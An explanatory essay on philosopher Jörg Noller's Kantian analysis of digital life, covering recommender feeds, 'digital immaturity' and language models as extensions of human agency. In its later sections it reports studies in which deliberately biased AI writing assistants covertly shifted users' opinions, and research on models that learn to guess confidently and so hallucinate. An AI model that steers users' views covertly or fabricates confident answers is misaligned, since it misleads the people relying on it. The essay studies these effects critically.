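# Jörg Noller on digital technology, AI and human freedom

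## Noller's starting point: Kant on freedom, and the idea of a digital lifeworld

Jörg Noller is a German philosopher who studies free will in Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) and his successors, and uses that work to examine how digital technology and artificial intelligence affect human freedom. He teaches at LMU Munich as a Privatdozent, a lecturer fully qualified for a professorship, and has held interim professorships at Konstanz and Augsburg, according to LMU Munich's *PD Dr. Jörg Noller*. His dissertation on individual freedom after Kant became the book *Die Bestimmung des Willens* (2015), "The Determination of the Will". With John Walsh he edited *Kant's Early Critics on Freedom of the Will* (2022), which contains eighteen works in new English translations, many of them the first (Heide 2024). Since 2024 he has coordinated *Philosophy of Digitality*, a research network on AI, virtual reality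 and the internet under the DFG, Germany's main public funder of research.

Most of Noller's books are in German, including the two on digital life: *Digitalität* (2022), a short essay developed from themes in talks he gave at Munich in 2019, and *Was ist digitale Aufklärung?* (2024), "What is digital enlightenment?". In his papers on AI, which are mostly in English, he argues, among other things, that AI extends human agency and has no purposes of its own. All of this relies on an assumption from his work on Kant that people can give up their freedom by their own doing. The assumption is less obvious than it sounds, and Kant's first readers argued about it for more than a decade.

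### Autonomy and heteronomy

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz had already argued that the real question about freedom is whether a person's mind is free. He complained that the everyday sense of the word, in which a person is free when nobody stops her from doing what she wants, misses this question. Kant agrees and takes the argument further. Imhof and Noller (2021) reconstruct his argument in *Kants Freiheitsbegriff (1786–1800)*, an edition of twenty-three texts from the debate that followed.

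Kant starts from the idea that a will is free only if natural causes do not determine what it does. He therefore needs the idea of a cause that starts a series of events without itself having an earlier cause. He calls this transcendental freedom. We cannot observe such a beginning, because everything we observe has an earlier cause. Theoretical reason can therefore show only that the idea is not contradictory, and Kant looks to moral life for evidence that this freedom is real.

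The idea of independence covers only what does not determine a free will. Kant argues that a free will also needs a law, because a will without one would act at random, which he dismisses as an absurdity. This law cannot be a law of nature. It also cannot come from an object that the person happens to want, because the object would then govern her will through her desire. Once Kant has set aside every particular object, only the universal form of a law is left, which requires her to act on rules that she could will as rules for everyone. Kant calls this the moral law. Her own reason gives her this law, so she obeys nothing foreign to her when she follows it. Autonomy is governing one's will by such a law. Heteronomy is letting something other than one's own reason determine the will, such as desire, authority or a mechanical rule.

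Suppose a customer leaving a bakery notices that the assistant has given her ten euros too much in change, and she goes back to return it. If she does so because she fears the camera above the till, her will is heteronomous. It is also heteronomous if she returns the money because she likes the assistant, or only because her parents taught her to. She acts autonomously if she returns it because she sees that "keep what belongs to others when it suits you" is not a rule she could will for everybody. An onlooker would see the same act each time. Nobody forces her in any of these cases, which is why heteronomy is easy to confuse with freedom in the everyday sense.

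Kant describes the law as a person's own and yet universal, so autonomy in this sense does not mean making up one's own morality. In a chapter of Noller's collection *Freiheit* (2024), the philosopher Martin Bondeli writes that a person gives herself the law by recognising and applying it, not by creating it at will.

### Can a wrong act be free?

Suppose that the customer keeps the ten euros. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant had written that a free will and a will under moral laws are one and the same. Her will does not follow the moral law when she keeps the money. If being free simply consists in following that law, she is not free when she does this, and it is hard to see how anyone could blame her. Yet Kant had introduced transcendental freedom as the ground of "imputability", our holding people to account for what they do. His theory now seemed to imply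 that people are responsible only for their good deeds.

On a milder reading of the sentence, a will stands "under" a law when the law binds it, whether or not the will obeys. This reading removes the contradiction but does not explain the disobedient will. Imhof and Noller find that Kant left open how to think of a person's free decision in the face of evil.

Carl Christian Erhard Schmid, a follower of Kant at Jena, accepted the harsh consequence. In his 1790 treatise on moral philosophy, he held that acts are free and attributable only if reason determines them by its own activity, and that immoral acts occur when sensibility, the side of us that feels and desires, restricts reason. Schmid called this view "intelligible fatalism". "Intelligible" is Kant's term for what lies outside time and experience. On this view, nothing in the customer's past compels her to keep the money, but she also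 has no control over whether her reason prevails.

Karl Leonhard Reinhold, also at Jena, thought that this gave up everything that mattered. In 1792 he distinguished practical reason, which gives the law, from the will, which is the person's capacity to follow that law or break it. Schmid had treated the two as one. In the definition that Bondeli cites, free will is a person's capacity to determine herself to satisfy a desire or leave it unsatisfied, either in accordance with the practical law or against it. A good will and a bad will are then two uses of the same capacity. The customer herself makes the decision, rather than her wish for the money or her reason, and keeping the money is as much her own act as returning it would have been. Some critics have accused Reinhold of relying on little more than an inner feeling of freedom. Walsh (2020) defends him by pointing to his argument that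 moral responsibility is impossible without a free will of this kind.

Readers trained in the older German philosophy saw a problem with his answer at once. If neither desire nor reason settles what the customer does, it is unclear what explains her keeping the money. Leibniz and Christian Wolff had taught that every choice has a sufficient reason, and Wolff compared the will to a pair of scales and its motives to the weights. Christian August Crusius had objected that a will can be enough to bring about an act without anything fixing in advance which act it will be. His critics took him to be defending choice for no reason at all, which nearly everyone in the debate after Kant, Kantian or not, regarded as untenable. In 1793 Leonhard Creuzer rejected both Schmid's and Reinhold's positions and drew a sceptical conclusion.

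Kant took up the matter in his book on religion, also published in 1793. He wrote that a desire can determine a person's choice only insofar as she has taken it up into her maxim, the general rule on which she acts. The ten euros tempt the customer, but temptation alone does not make her keep them. She also has to make it her rule to keep what she can get away with. Kant clarified his terms in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). *Wille*, the will in the strict sense, is practical reason insofar as it gives the law. *Willkür*, the power of choice, adopts maxims and leads to action. Kant calls only the power of choice free, and says the will is neither free nor unfree because it only gives the law and performs no acts.

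This sounds like Reinhold's distinction, but Kant refused to follow Reinhold in defining freedom of choice as a capacity to choose for or against the moral law. He conceded that people often choose against it, but held that the real capacity is to follow the law that reason gives, and that departing from it is a failure of that capacity. Reinhold attacked this view in print within the year. Imhof and Noller find Kant conceptually undecided here, and they argue that Schmid's problem returns if the power of choice is not a power to choose between moral and immoral maxims.

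Noller's interest in Reinhold does not by itself make him a Reinholdian. *Practical reason is not the will* (2019), his article on what he calls Reinhold's dilemma, examines how Reinhold tried to account for blame by separating reason from will, and relates the result to recent theories of how a person determines her own will. In their 2021 introduction, Imhof and Noller warn against one way of developing such a view, that of the twentieth-century American philosopher Roderick Chisholm. He held that a responsible person causes her acts without anything, including her own desires, causing her to do so. Imhof and Noller object that nothing can then be said about the acting self, because the wishes and history that make this customer *this* customer play no part in the decision. They turn to Robert Kane, who requires that a free act have the person as its ultimate source and also be intelligible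 through reasons. Pure reason alone, as in Schmid, fails the first requirement when the act is wrong, while a bare power to go either way seems to fail the second.

Noller's most definite commitment is in *Kant über Unmündigkeit und Heteronomie* (2025), which argues that for Kant both heteronomy and immaturity are self-incurred, and that each person is responsible for overcoming their own. This view is incompatible with Schmid's fatalism. It does not explain exactly how a person freely chooses heteronomy. Noller returns to that question in *The Fate of Choice* (2025), which asks whether we are free to act immorally and, if so, how.

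The dispute bears on immaturity (*Unmündigkeit*), Kant's word for failing to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. In his essay on enlightenment, he calls it self-incurred when the cause is a lack of resolve or courage. A man might, for example, vote as his brother tells him because thinking about politics is a bother. If Schmid is right, the man's love of comfort has got in the way of his reason, and "self-incurred" is the wrong word. We might pity him or try to train him, but it would be wrong to reproach him. If he has made it his own rule to let his brother decide, it makes sense to reproach him and to appeal to him to stop. Noller's criticism of how people live with algorithms is such an appeal, so it depends on heteronomy being something a person can choose. The criticism therefore doesn't extend to people who had no real chance to think for themselves. A small child,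 or the victim of a deception he could not have noticed, may be completely dependent without being at fault.

### Digitality and the digital lifeworld

To apply these ideas to phones and algorithms, Noller needs an account of what they are to the people who use them. His central term is *digitality* (*Digitalität*), which he takes from the cultural theorist Felix Stalder's *Kultur der Digitalität* (2016). Following Stalder, Noller separates the term from the catchword "digitisation" from the start, as Zolles (2022) observes in a review of *Digitalität*. Digitisation is a technical process, such as a city scanning its paper maps. Digitality is digital technology as people live with it, with a meaning of its own in their practices. For instance, friends no longer set a meeting place because each can follow the other's position on a screen.

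Some philosophers in the field define "digital" differently. In a joint interview of May 2023, published as Geiger, Gramelsberger and colleagues' *Philosophical Digitality Research*, Gabriele Gramelsberger reserves the word for what computers control. Sybille Krämer applies it whenever a continuum is broken up into separate elements that people can recombine, so even the alphabet counts. Noller places himself between them. He starts from the new media but is interested in how they enter everyday practice.

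The word *lifeworld* comes from the phenomenologist Edmund Husserl and means the world as people ordinarily live in it, before any science describes it. The digital lifeworld is this everyday world of practices and purposes insofar as digital technology has become part of it. In *Digitalität* Noller makes the strong claim that it is a new ontological structure, a new way for things to exist, which the philosophy of technology or of media cannot grasp with its existing concepts. He distinguishes this claim from speculation that turns digital technology into science fiction. For Noller, what happens online is real because it has effects. In the interview Krämer objects that talking about the virtual makes it easy to overlook the electricity and other resources it runs on. Noller accepts that the virtual has a material basis but denies that this makes it any less real. He compares it to a banknote,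 which also has a material basis and whose value is both virtual and real.

In the 2019 talk *„Interobjektivität“*, Noller argues that digital things are new because they exist differently from ordinary objects. They are closely networked with one another, and they include the person who knows and produces them, in a way he leaves for further analysis. He calls this kind of existence *interobjectivity*. A paper notebook in a drawer stays the same notebook, no matter who has forgotten it. When five people edit a document online, it is harder to say what the one object is, because there are copies on several machines and what each person sees depends on the links, the permissions and the other four people.

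In a second talk of the same year, *Dritte Natur?*, Noller broadens the idea by asking whether digitality forms a third nature that needs its own categories. First nature is what physics can describe completely, and second nature is culture. The categories he proposes are interobjectivity, transsubjectivity (a reach beyond the single subject) and "atopic presentism" (a presence tied to no place). *Digitalität* keeps the first two as chapters, alongside one on "ubipresence".

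This may not amount to a third nature. Banknotes, laws and languages also exist only through the people who use them, and they have always been networked in their way, so digitality could simply be faster culture. Noller replies in the talk that the logic of space and time has changed. That is a real difference, though it is harder to say whether it is one of kind or of degree. His later paper *Third Nature*, in the journal *Topoi*, describes third nature somewhat differently, as a hybrid that arises where the earlier natures interact, and as both a normative and an ontological category.

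A person's place in this world matters more to the question of freedom than the number of natures does. If digital things include the people who use them, she does not stand outside them as she stands outside a hammer, and her habits help to shape the space in which she then has to think and choose. In the interview, Noller says this space can widen or collapse. Digital media can increase people's autonomy by giving them many more options. But these media also operate largely out of sight, and he sees a great danger that people will come to depend on them.

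## The personalised feed: how algorithms can keep people immature

Much of what people read and watch on their phones reaches them through a recommender, a program that ranks articles and videos by how likely a particular user is to open them. Noller thinks a feed ranked this way can keep a user immature in Kant's sense, even though she is as free as before in the everyday sense. She can scroll past whatever she dislikes, and nobody stops her from buying a newspaper instead. Noller's argument combines a description of how recommenders work with a reading of Kant's essay "What is Enlightenment?" (1784).

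### The recommender loop

Suppose a woman gets her news from a single app, and her city plans to close its centre to cars. She has no settled view of the plan. One evening the app shows her a video in which a shopkeeper complains that the closure will ruin him, and she watches it to the end. The recommender compares her record with those of other users. People who finished this video also tended to finish others by angry shopkeepers and motorists, so it puts two of these near the top of her feed the next morning. A long interview with the city's traffic planner is so far down that she never reaches it. She watches one of the videos, which adds to her record, and the company later retrains the recommender on what all its users have watched. After a month she believes that the whole city is against the plan.

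In *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction* (2025), Noller takes his account of this loop from Dino Pedreschi and colleagues, who call it human–AI coevolution, a process in which people and algorithms continuously influence each other. What users do becomes data that train the model. The model's output then shapes what users prefer and do next, which supplies more data. Noller had already pointed out in *Robots, Emotions, and Interobjectivity* (2022) that this differs from ordinary tools, such as hammers, which do not take in their users' preferences.

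The loop also affects people the woman has never met. Recommenders adapt to the pooled behaviour of many users, so her evening with the shopkeeper slightly raises the chance that a stranger with similar habits will see him too. As Noller describes it, individual intentions enter collective patterns, which then influence individuals. Without taking a side on cars, the recommender affects which intentions are likely to occur to her, so she readily thinks of signing a petition against the closure but hardly ever of reading the traffic study.

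Pedreschi and colleagues link the loop to effects that are often unintended, including polarised opinion, conformist behaviour and filter bubbles. A filter bubble, a term Eli Pariser popularised in a 2011 book, is the narrow selection of information that surrounds a user when algorithms tailor what she sees. Noller's criticism in *Extended human agency* (2024) is harsher. He writes that filter bubbles pass for objective reality but manipulate users, mainly for economic reasons, by presenting only what may be of commercial interest to the institutions that created the system.

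"Manipulate" suggests that somebody means to mislead her, which is hard to reconcile with an unintended side effect. The two descriptions are compatible if the company wants her to spend time in the app and the narrowing is a by-product, so that nobody there needs to care about traffic in her city. The selection still serves ends other than hers, as Noller complains, but the company's fault is closer to carelessness than to propaganda.

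A newspaper also selects its stories and has to make money, but its readers all get the same front page and can see whose paper it is. One of the woman's colleagues, who cycles to work, may have a feed full of people praising the closure. Neither sees the other's feed, so each can easily mistake a personalised selection for the city's opinion.

### Kant's essay applied to the feed

Kant says that so many people gladly remain minors long after nature has released them from guidance because of laziness and cowardice. *Beyond Our Behavior* (2020) uses this passage to interpret the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as a law about people's critical use of their own reason. Kant also lists the guardians who make immaturity comfortable: a book that understands for me, a pastor who has a conscience for me, and a physician who judges my diet. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026),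 which discusses AI in mathematics, adds "a machine that proves for me" to the list. Each of these guardians takes over a particular activity. A feed can take over a person's judgement of what deserves her attention, and she may not notice.

Noller relies on a less famous phrase from the same essay. Kant calls "statutes and formulas" mechanical tools and describes them as the shackles of a perpetual immaturity. A man who answers every moral question with a sentence from his catechism, for example, no longer has to think about any of them. Noller proposes to transfer this insight to AI. Applied to the feed, his argument runs as follows:

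1. People remain immature when they let statutes and formulas, applied mechanically, take the place of their own judgement.
2. An algorithm can play the part of such a formula. A recommender does so when its ranking settles what the woman attends to and, through that, what she thinks about the closure.
3. If she follows the ranking without examining it, something other than her own reason determines what she thinks and does. This is heteronomy.
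4. Immaturity and heteronomy are self-incurred, so it is her own task to leave them behind.

The last step comes from the PhilPeople abstract of *Kant über Unmündigkeit und Heteronomie*, where Noller writes that immaturity can be understood adequately only in relation to moral self-legislation. He applies the same reading of Kant to AI in *A Kantian Critique of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where he examines the conditions under which people interact with AI systems rather than what the systems can do. He concludes that digital technologies increasingly mediate our rational autonomy and may undermine it.

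The comparison between algorithms and formulas is not exact. The man with the catechism knows its sentences and applies them himself, while the woman sees only the results of the rule behind her feed. Her situation is closer to that of a parishioner who relies on his pastor. The argument still holds, because Kant objects to guardians as well as to formulas. Because the rule is hidden from her, she cannot check it, but she can examine the ranking by asking what is missing from her feed and who gains from what is there.

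Heteronomy is also too broad to explain what is wrong with a feed. On Kant's account, a man who picks a film because he likes westerns lets a desire determine his will, but there is nothing wrong with his choice. The same is true of the woman if she unwinds with cooking videos on the app. The charge of immaturity is convincing when she should form her own judgement, for instance because the city is holding a referendum on the closure. By tying immaturity so closely to moral self-legislation, Noller risks making every idle hour on the phone look like a moral failure, which weakens his argument.

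### What Noller recommends

Noller asks in *Digitalität* how we can leave our self-incurred digital immaturity. Zolles reports that Noller thinks digital enlightenment requires both critical reflection on virtual reality and practice in it, and that he even describes playing computer games as a way of philosophising. His answer therefore does not involve giving up the phone. Players often learn how a game works by trying things and seeing what happens, and the woman could treat her feed the same way. She could search for the interview with the traffic planner, watch it, and look at what the app offers her the next day. She would then see how far her own behaviour shapes what she gets. Noller has also written an article on using YouTube and digital games in philosophy classes. In 2024 he returned to the subject in *Was ist digitale Aufklärung?*, whose subtitle means "With Kant towards media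 maturity".

His other remedy is what Kant called the public use of reason. Kant used "private" and "public" in unusual senses. A person uses her reason privately when she uses it within a post entrusted to her, as an army officer does when he carries out an order, or a clergyman when he teaches the doctrine of his church. The officer uses his reason publicly when he publishes a criticism of the army for the whole reading public. Kant accepted limits on the private use of reason but demanded freedom for the public use.

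Noller draws this distinction when he discusses the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who describes digital processes as merging into everyday life without friction. Noller finds this description morally neutral, which raises the question of whether it would also fit a totalitarian use of people's preferences. He wants digital technology to serve human ends instead. People would share their interests, knowledge and feelings across the network, and ideally this exchange would become a public use of reason.

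The woman might start by asking anyone who cares to answer, under the shopkeeper's video, what happened to the shops in another city that closed its centre. But her question may reach people who disagree with her only if the same kind of ranking that brought her the video shows it to them. She cannot solve this problem by courage alone, though it is not entirely new, since writers in Kant's time depended on publishers and censors.

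Kant thought that a public was more likely to enlighten itself than an isolated person, and that it would almost certainly do so if left free. An article from BzKJ, Germany's federal agency for protecting children and young people in the media, connects this remark with the journals, coffee houses and salons of his day, and discusses thinking for oneself together with others. The woman may therefore gain more from lunch with the colleague who cycles than from an evening spent adjusting the app.

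In *Conceptual Enlightenment* (2025), Noller argues that the hypertextual form of Denis Diderot's *Encyclopédie* reconciles receiving knowledge through a medium with thinking for oneself. This suggests what a better medium than the feed would be like. A reader who reaches a cross-reference decides whether to follow it, whereas an app that starts the next video automatically makes that decision for the viewer. Noller can therefore criticise the feed without objecting to media in general, and a company could meet part of his criticism by changing the design.

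### The virtual imperative

In *Digitalität* Noller also offers a rule for life online, the virtual imperative, modelled on Kant's categorical imperative. Translated from the German that Zolles quotes, it reads: act so that your networking enlarges the virtual space for action.

Taken literally, the rule is too easy to satisfy. The company behind the app could claim to follow it, because users can choose among far more videos than any library holds. The woman also gains options, such as joining a group that campaigns against the closure, even while her picture of the city narrows. People who harass the traffic planner online together also increase what they can do as a group. Kant's categorical imperative is a test of whether everyone could will the rule a person acts on, whereas Noller's wording calls for an increase, and more room for some people can mean less for others.

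Noller's 2022 paper on robots contains a restriction that would help. He requires that the interaction between humans and machines serve human ends and not treat people as mere instruments. With this condition added, the harassers fail the test, and so does a feed that treats users' attention only as something to sell to advertisers. But the condition is an old Kantian one, and it is now the main reason these cases fail.

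The virtual imperative is more useful for judging small acts such as sharing a video. Noller borrows the word "prosumer" from the futurist Alvin Toffler for people who produce the digital lifeworld while they consume it. When the woman forwards the angriest clip to her friends, she also supplies data that can push it into strangers' feeds. Even watching it to the end slightly contributes to this. People usually regard what they watch as their own business, and the imperative gives them a reason to reconsider. A single click has a tiny effect, so the duty is modest, rather like the duty to vote.

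Reviewers wanted more detail at about this point in the book. Gregor Bös, in his review of *Digitalität*, admires the range of topics in about a hundred pages but finds some "appetizers, rather than main dishes", with the best parts at the start and digital ethics near the end. Zolles also finds parts of the second half less thorough. According to *Jana Baum reviews “Digitality” by Jörg Noller* (2024), a notice from the German research institute CAIS, Baum's review in the *Philosophisches Jahrbuch* highlights the book's contribution to the philosophy of the digital world.

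### Is the user to blame?

Kant calls immaturity "self-incurred" only when it comes from a lack of resolve or courage, so it matters what the woman knows about her feed and what she can do about it. Kant's charge fits her well if she knows that the app ranks videos by her past viewing and that she could switch this off, but leaves it on because the other setting takes more effort. If she believes that the app shows everyone the main stories of the day, the charge does not fit, because she lacks information that courage cannot supply. *Vortrag Stuttgart Ethik Digitalisierung* (2019), the slides of a German lecture on digital ethics, approaches digital maturity in this way. It quotes Kant's definition, followed by questions about what we would have to know, and how we would have to be able to act, to live a digitally mature life.

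Many users are probably somewhere in between. The woman may know roughly how the feed works and decide to read the planner's report, yet still be watching videos an hour later. Noller calls this "digital akrasia", Jesper Aagaard's term for acting against one's better judgement under the lure of a device. Kant would presumably call it a lack of resolve, but the company shares the blame if it designed the app to wear down her resolve.

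Noller's view that people must overcome their own immaturity seems to conflict with his paper on coevolution, where he writes that responsibility cannot lie solely with the user or the designer, because it arises from the whole set of interactions in which an AI system operates. The claims are compatible if someone can have a task without being at fault for what made it necessary. A patient has to do his own physiotherapy even if another driver caused the accident. Similarly, only the woman can start to think for herself, whoever got her out of the habit. But it would then be wrong to call her immaturity self-incurred, and Noller could offer her advice but not reproach her.

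Some recent scholarship on Kant gives the guardians a larger role. Stader (2025), in *Unmündigkeit*, understands immaturity as a social relation in which one person's use of a capacity replaces another's. Children need such a relation for a time, but it can also establish dependence and domination. David Owen, in *Autorität, Öffentlichkeit und der Geist der Freiheit*, reads Kant's essays as an intervention addressed to guardians, the public and the state. On these readings, Kant's essay gives grounds for criticising the company that runs the app as well as the woman who uses it. Noller ends his 2022 paper by saying that whether AI enhances or restricts freedom will depend on legislation and cultural guidance.

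Zolles asks how much people's social milieu affects their ability to act in the digital world and their willingness to take part. The woman in the example has colleagues who argue with her and enough free time to compare sources. A cleaner on night shifts who reads the news on his phone between buses may have as much courage but far less opportunity to use it. An imperative addressed to a single "you" does not account for this difference. Noller's appeal to law and culture allows for it, but he does not say what the cleaner would need.

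Teaching people to reflect on digital media will not automatically close the gap either. Filk (2026) observes in *The Obsolescence of Enlightenment?* that media education programmes often fail to reach those who need them most. If people overcome digital immaturity through practice, that practice may mainly help those who were already close to overcoming it.

### How much depends on filter bubbles?

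Noller's claim that filter bubbles distort users' view of reality is partly empirical, but in *Extended human agency* he supports it with Pariser's 2011 book and gives no measurements. Researchers have long disputed how common filter bubbles are and how much they change what people think, so the claim needs more support.

The recommender loop does not prove that the woman is in a filter bubble. Its possible effects include both polarisation and conformism, although one divides people and the other makes them more alike. The loop could even widen what she sees, for instance if the company trained its model on which videos users still found worthwhile a week later. To show that she is in a filter bubble, a researcher would have to compare her feed with what she would have read without it, because she might have sought out the angry shopkeepers anyway. The researcher would need further evidence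 to show that the videos changed her mind.

The Kantian argument does not require this much. Stader (2024), in *Inversion der Aufklärung*, points out that Kant's contemporaries thought of enlightenment as discovering and spreading true knowledge and removing errors, while Kant emphasised using one's own faculties independently. Suppose the company repairs the app, so that the woman gets the shopkeeper and the planner in equal measure and every video is accurate. If she then adopts whatever opinion appears at the top, she is better informed but still immature. A man who has compared several newspapers and decided to read only one has thought for himself, even though his view of the city may be narrower than hers.

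Evidence against filter bubbles would therefore weaken Noller's claim that people mistake their feeds for objective reality, but it would have little effect on his claim that feeds can keep people immature. To test the second claim, researchers would have to find out whether people judge less for themselves when they rely on a feed than they did when they relied on newspapers and television, which cannot be learned by counting the opinions in their feeds.

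## The language model: whether AI extends a person's purposes or shapes them

A recommender chooses among things other people have made, whereas a chatbot writes new text in response to what someone types. The chatbot can therefore affect that person's thinking at an earlier stage. Suppose the head of a small town library has to advise the council on whether to stop opening on Sundays. Few visitors come, the shift is expensive, and she has not made up her mind. She gives a chatbot the visitor numbers and the budget and asks for a memo. The draft recommends closing on Sundays and spending the savings on longer weekday hours, an option she had not thought of. She likes it, changes a few words and sends the memo to the council.

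She wanted a memo and got one, so the chatbot can be described as carrying out her purpose. But she now also wants something she did not want that morning, so the exchange can be described as having left her with a new purpose. Noller's 2024 and 2025 papers support both descriptions, though the two are not obviously compatible.

### The extension relation

In *Extended human agency*, Noller rejects four views of AI. On the simulation view, the chatbot imitates human rationality. On the instrumentalist view, it is just a tool, like the librarian's calculator. On the anthropomorphic view, it is human-like, so the librarian has in effect consulted a colleague. On the indifference view, which Noller links to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, AI and human rationality will merge as technology progresses.

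The simulation account goes back to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 asking whether a computer could pass for a person in conversation. John Searle objected that computers only manipulate symbols by their form, without understanding their meaning, so they simulate thinking but don't duplicate it. Noller thinks this dispute matters only as long as we treat the machine as a subject that either thinks or does not. He looks instead at how people and the system interact. Similarly, the tool view fails because people are part of how AI works. For example, the chatbot's training data may have included something the librarian once wrote for the library's website.

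To say what the relation is, Noller goes through four that the philosopher of technology Don Ihde distinguished.

| Ihde's relation | Example or mark | Why Noller does not place AI here |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | Glasses, which change how the wearer sees | It comes close, but AI is a process that people take part in, unlike a pair of glasses |
| Hermeneutic | A thermometer, whose number someone has to interpret | People also contribute to the database, so they do more than read off results |
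| Alterity | Technology that appears as something other than the user; Ihde put computers here | AI belongs to the lifeworld, where the line between human and machine blurs |
| Background | Technology that runs unnoticed | This underestimates AI's importance |

Noller therefore adds a fifth, the extension relation, in which AI is part of how the librarian thinks and acts. He builds on Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that things outside the head can form part of a person's thinking. Noller applies their thesis to acting as well. He argues that language makes this possible because it conveys people's purposes as well as their thoughts.

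A chatbot still looks like a good example of alterity, because the librarian types a question and something answers. Noller allows for this experience at the end of the paper, where he warns that AI may confront people as a foreign object, or run in the background, if they fail to integrate it properly. He adds that they then become more dependent on experts. If integration can fail, the extension relation does not describe every use of AI. It is at least partly a standard, which the librarian's quick memo may not meet.

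### Heteronomous intelligence

Noller observes that most conceptions of intelligence include the capacity to realise purposes. He calls intelligence autonomous when a subject sets its own purpose, and heteronomous when the purpose comes from something else. AI is always heteronomous in this sense. Some of its purposes come through its training data, because people wrote the texts in it to achieve something. Many of the memos a chatbot has learned from, for example, were presumably meant to persuade a committee to save money. Developers add purposes when they adjust the system until its output matches what people want, and the librarian adds hers when she types her request.

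The word is not a criticism here, since a chatbot has no will of its own to give up. But Noller demands that the database be as objective and neutral as possible. This is hard to reconcile with his account of what it contains, because texts that convey people's purposes will convey some purposes more than others.

In his 2022 essay on robots, Noller uses Kant's theory of judgement to draw the limit. Determining judgement applies a rule we already have to a case, while reflecting judgement starts from the case and looks for a rule. Noller thinks AI has a kind of determining judgement but not reflecting judgement. Once somebody has chosen cost per visitor as the measure, a chatbot can rank the opening hours by it. But a person has to reflect on whether this is the right measure for a building where a few people spend Sunday because it is warm.

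But the librarian never chose a measure. The draft used cost per visitor, and she did not notice that there was a choice. Noller could reply that the measure came from the people who wrote the earlier memos, so the purpose is still human, though not yet hers.

Luciano Floridi would describe the case differently. He counts AI systems as artificial agents and holds that they can be accountable, but that only people can be responsible. He draws a comparison with parents, who share responsibility for how their child behaves but are no longer legally accountable for it once the child reaches a certain age. If the memo contained a false visitor number, Floridi could hold the chatbot accountable without ascribing a mind to it. Noller agrees that AI is part of everyday life but objects to Floridi's description of it in terms of information. He wants one description that covers both the librarian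 and the chatbot, and he thinks purposes provide it. Noller would then trace the false number to what people wanted from the system and how they used it.

### How a language model affects what people intend

Noller continued this work in *Connectionism about human agency* (2025) and in his paper on coevolution from the same year. The coevolution paper draws on "4E" cognition, the view that thinking is embodied, embedded in surroundings, enactive (arising through active engagement with the world) and extended into tools. Language models have no bodies and fit this view poorly, so Noller calls them "linguistic enactors", meaning that they take part in human sense-making by responding in words.

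Like the recommender behind a feed, a language model influences which intentions a person can form. Reading the draft led the librarian to consider longer weekday hours. She did not consider a Sunday run by volunteers, because the draft left it out. For Noller, purpose arises in the relation between the model and the people who use it. The model itself predicts text from statistical patterns. Noller does not conclude that it has aims, and he concedes that calling AI itself "teleological" may mislead. He compares AI to architecture and public institutions, which structure what people can do without wanting anything.

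This changes the 2024 account, in which AI mainly extended purposes that people gave it. In the later account, the technology also shapes the purposes that people bring to it the next time they use it.

Noller applies his term interobjectivity to this entanglement. Bruno Latour had already used the word for the role of artefacts in social life, and Yuk Hui for the structured relations among digital objects. Noller is interested in how people extend, delegate and transform their intentions through algorithms that work on socially meaningful data. The memo is a good example because it combines the librarian's request with the phrasing and priorities of many strangers.

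Catrin Misselhorn, whose books on machine ethics Noller discusses in the 2022 essay, thinks he gives up too much of the distinction between subject and object. In *Artificial Systems*, Misselhorn (2022) replies that questions of responsibility arise only for agents, never for impersonal processes. She argues that people in the lifeworld distinguish agents from artefacts, so a philosophy of the lifeworld should too. She would keep subject and object at either end and add categories in between, such as artificial agents. She admits that she is attacking a deliberately strong version of his view, and in 2025 Noller denies that the coupling turns machines into social agents. Her point about responsibility still applies to the librarian, who cannot refer the council to a process when it wants an explanation from her.

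*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the kind of influence Noller describes. The researchers studied people who wrote about the effects of social media with an AI assistant that offered deliberately biased completions at the cursor. They interviewed 19 writers using replays of their sessions and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Writers who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to cover it, even after the researchers accounted for text accepted word for word. Many had read the suggestions before they finished working out their own ideas, yet they felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

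In two experiments with 2,582 people, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that writers' opinions also shifted toward the bias of the AI assistant they used (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*). Telling people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. Both teams deliberately biased their assistants, so the results show that AI can influence people, but not how much ordinary chatbots do. The librarian's situation may be worse in one respect, because she had a complete draft before she had written a sentence herself.

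### Hallucination and model collapse

Suppose the memo also cites a survey of library users that nobody carried out. Noller says such hallucinations occur because language models favour plausible text, which is coherent or true only as a by-product of the patterns they have learned. He also cites Kalai and colleagues, who show that models learn to guess when training rewards confident answers over abstaining.

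Model collapse takes longer. Shumailov and colleagues found that models lose rare but important patterns when they learn repeatedly from the output of earlier models instead of from human writing. If every library sends its council a memo written by a chatbot, and the memos become training data, one library's unusual local reason for staying open on Sundays may be among the first patterns that later models lose.

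Noller concludes that language models can reliably extend human agency only if people and machines regulate each other. The librarian has to check the survey, and people have to keep writing things that did not come from a model. But his argument from error is weaker than he suggests. He calls hallucination structural, but if developers partly cause it by rewarding guesses, they can also reduce it. There will then be less reason to check facts as models improve, but the question of what the library is for will remain.

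Kalai and colleagues' finding also complicates the idea of heteronomous intelligence. Presumably no developer wanted a model that guesses. The tendency to guess came from outside the model, as Noller's theory requires, but nobody gave it to the model as a purpose. It is therefore safer to claim that people cause AI to have its purposes than that they intend those purposes.

### Three objections to a harmonious picture

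"Extension" sounds like a gain, and Noller discusses three authors who doubt that it usually is one.

Jesper Aagaard criticises a "dogma of harmony" in the 4E literature, the tendency to assume that people and technology cooperate. He points to digital akrasia and to deskilling, the loss of abilities through reliance on automated systems. Noller accepts this criticism and also considers Robert Clowes's view that digital technologies help to constitute human agency and can support planning and self-control, though they may inhibit autonomy when their workings stay hidden. Noller concludes that an account of AI has to cover both the harmful and the supportive cases.

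Noller does not supply evidence of how serious deskilling is. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people. In one, some participants answered five reading questions with a GPT-5 assistant available, while the others worked without AI. The researchers then gave everyone three more questions without AI. The group that had been given the assistant got 76% right, against 89% for the others, and skipped 8% of the questions, against 1%. The skipping may point to a loss of resolve rather than of skill.

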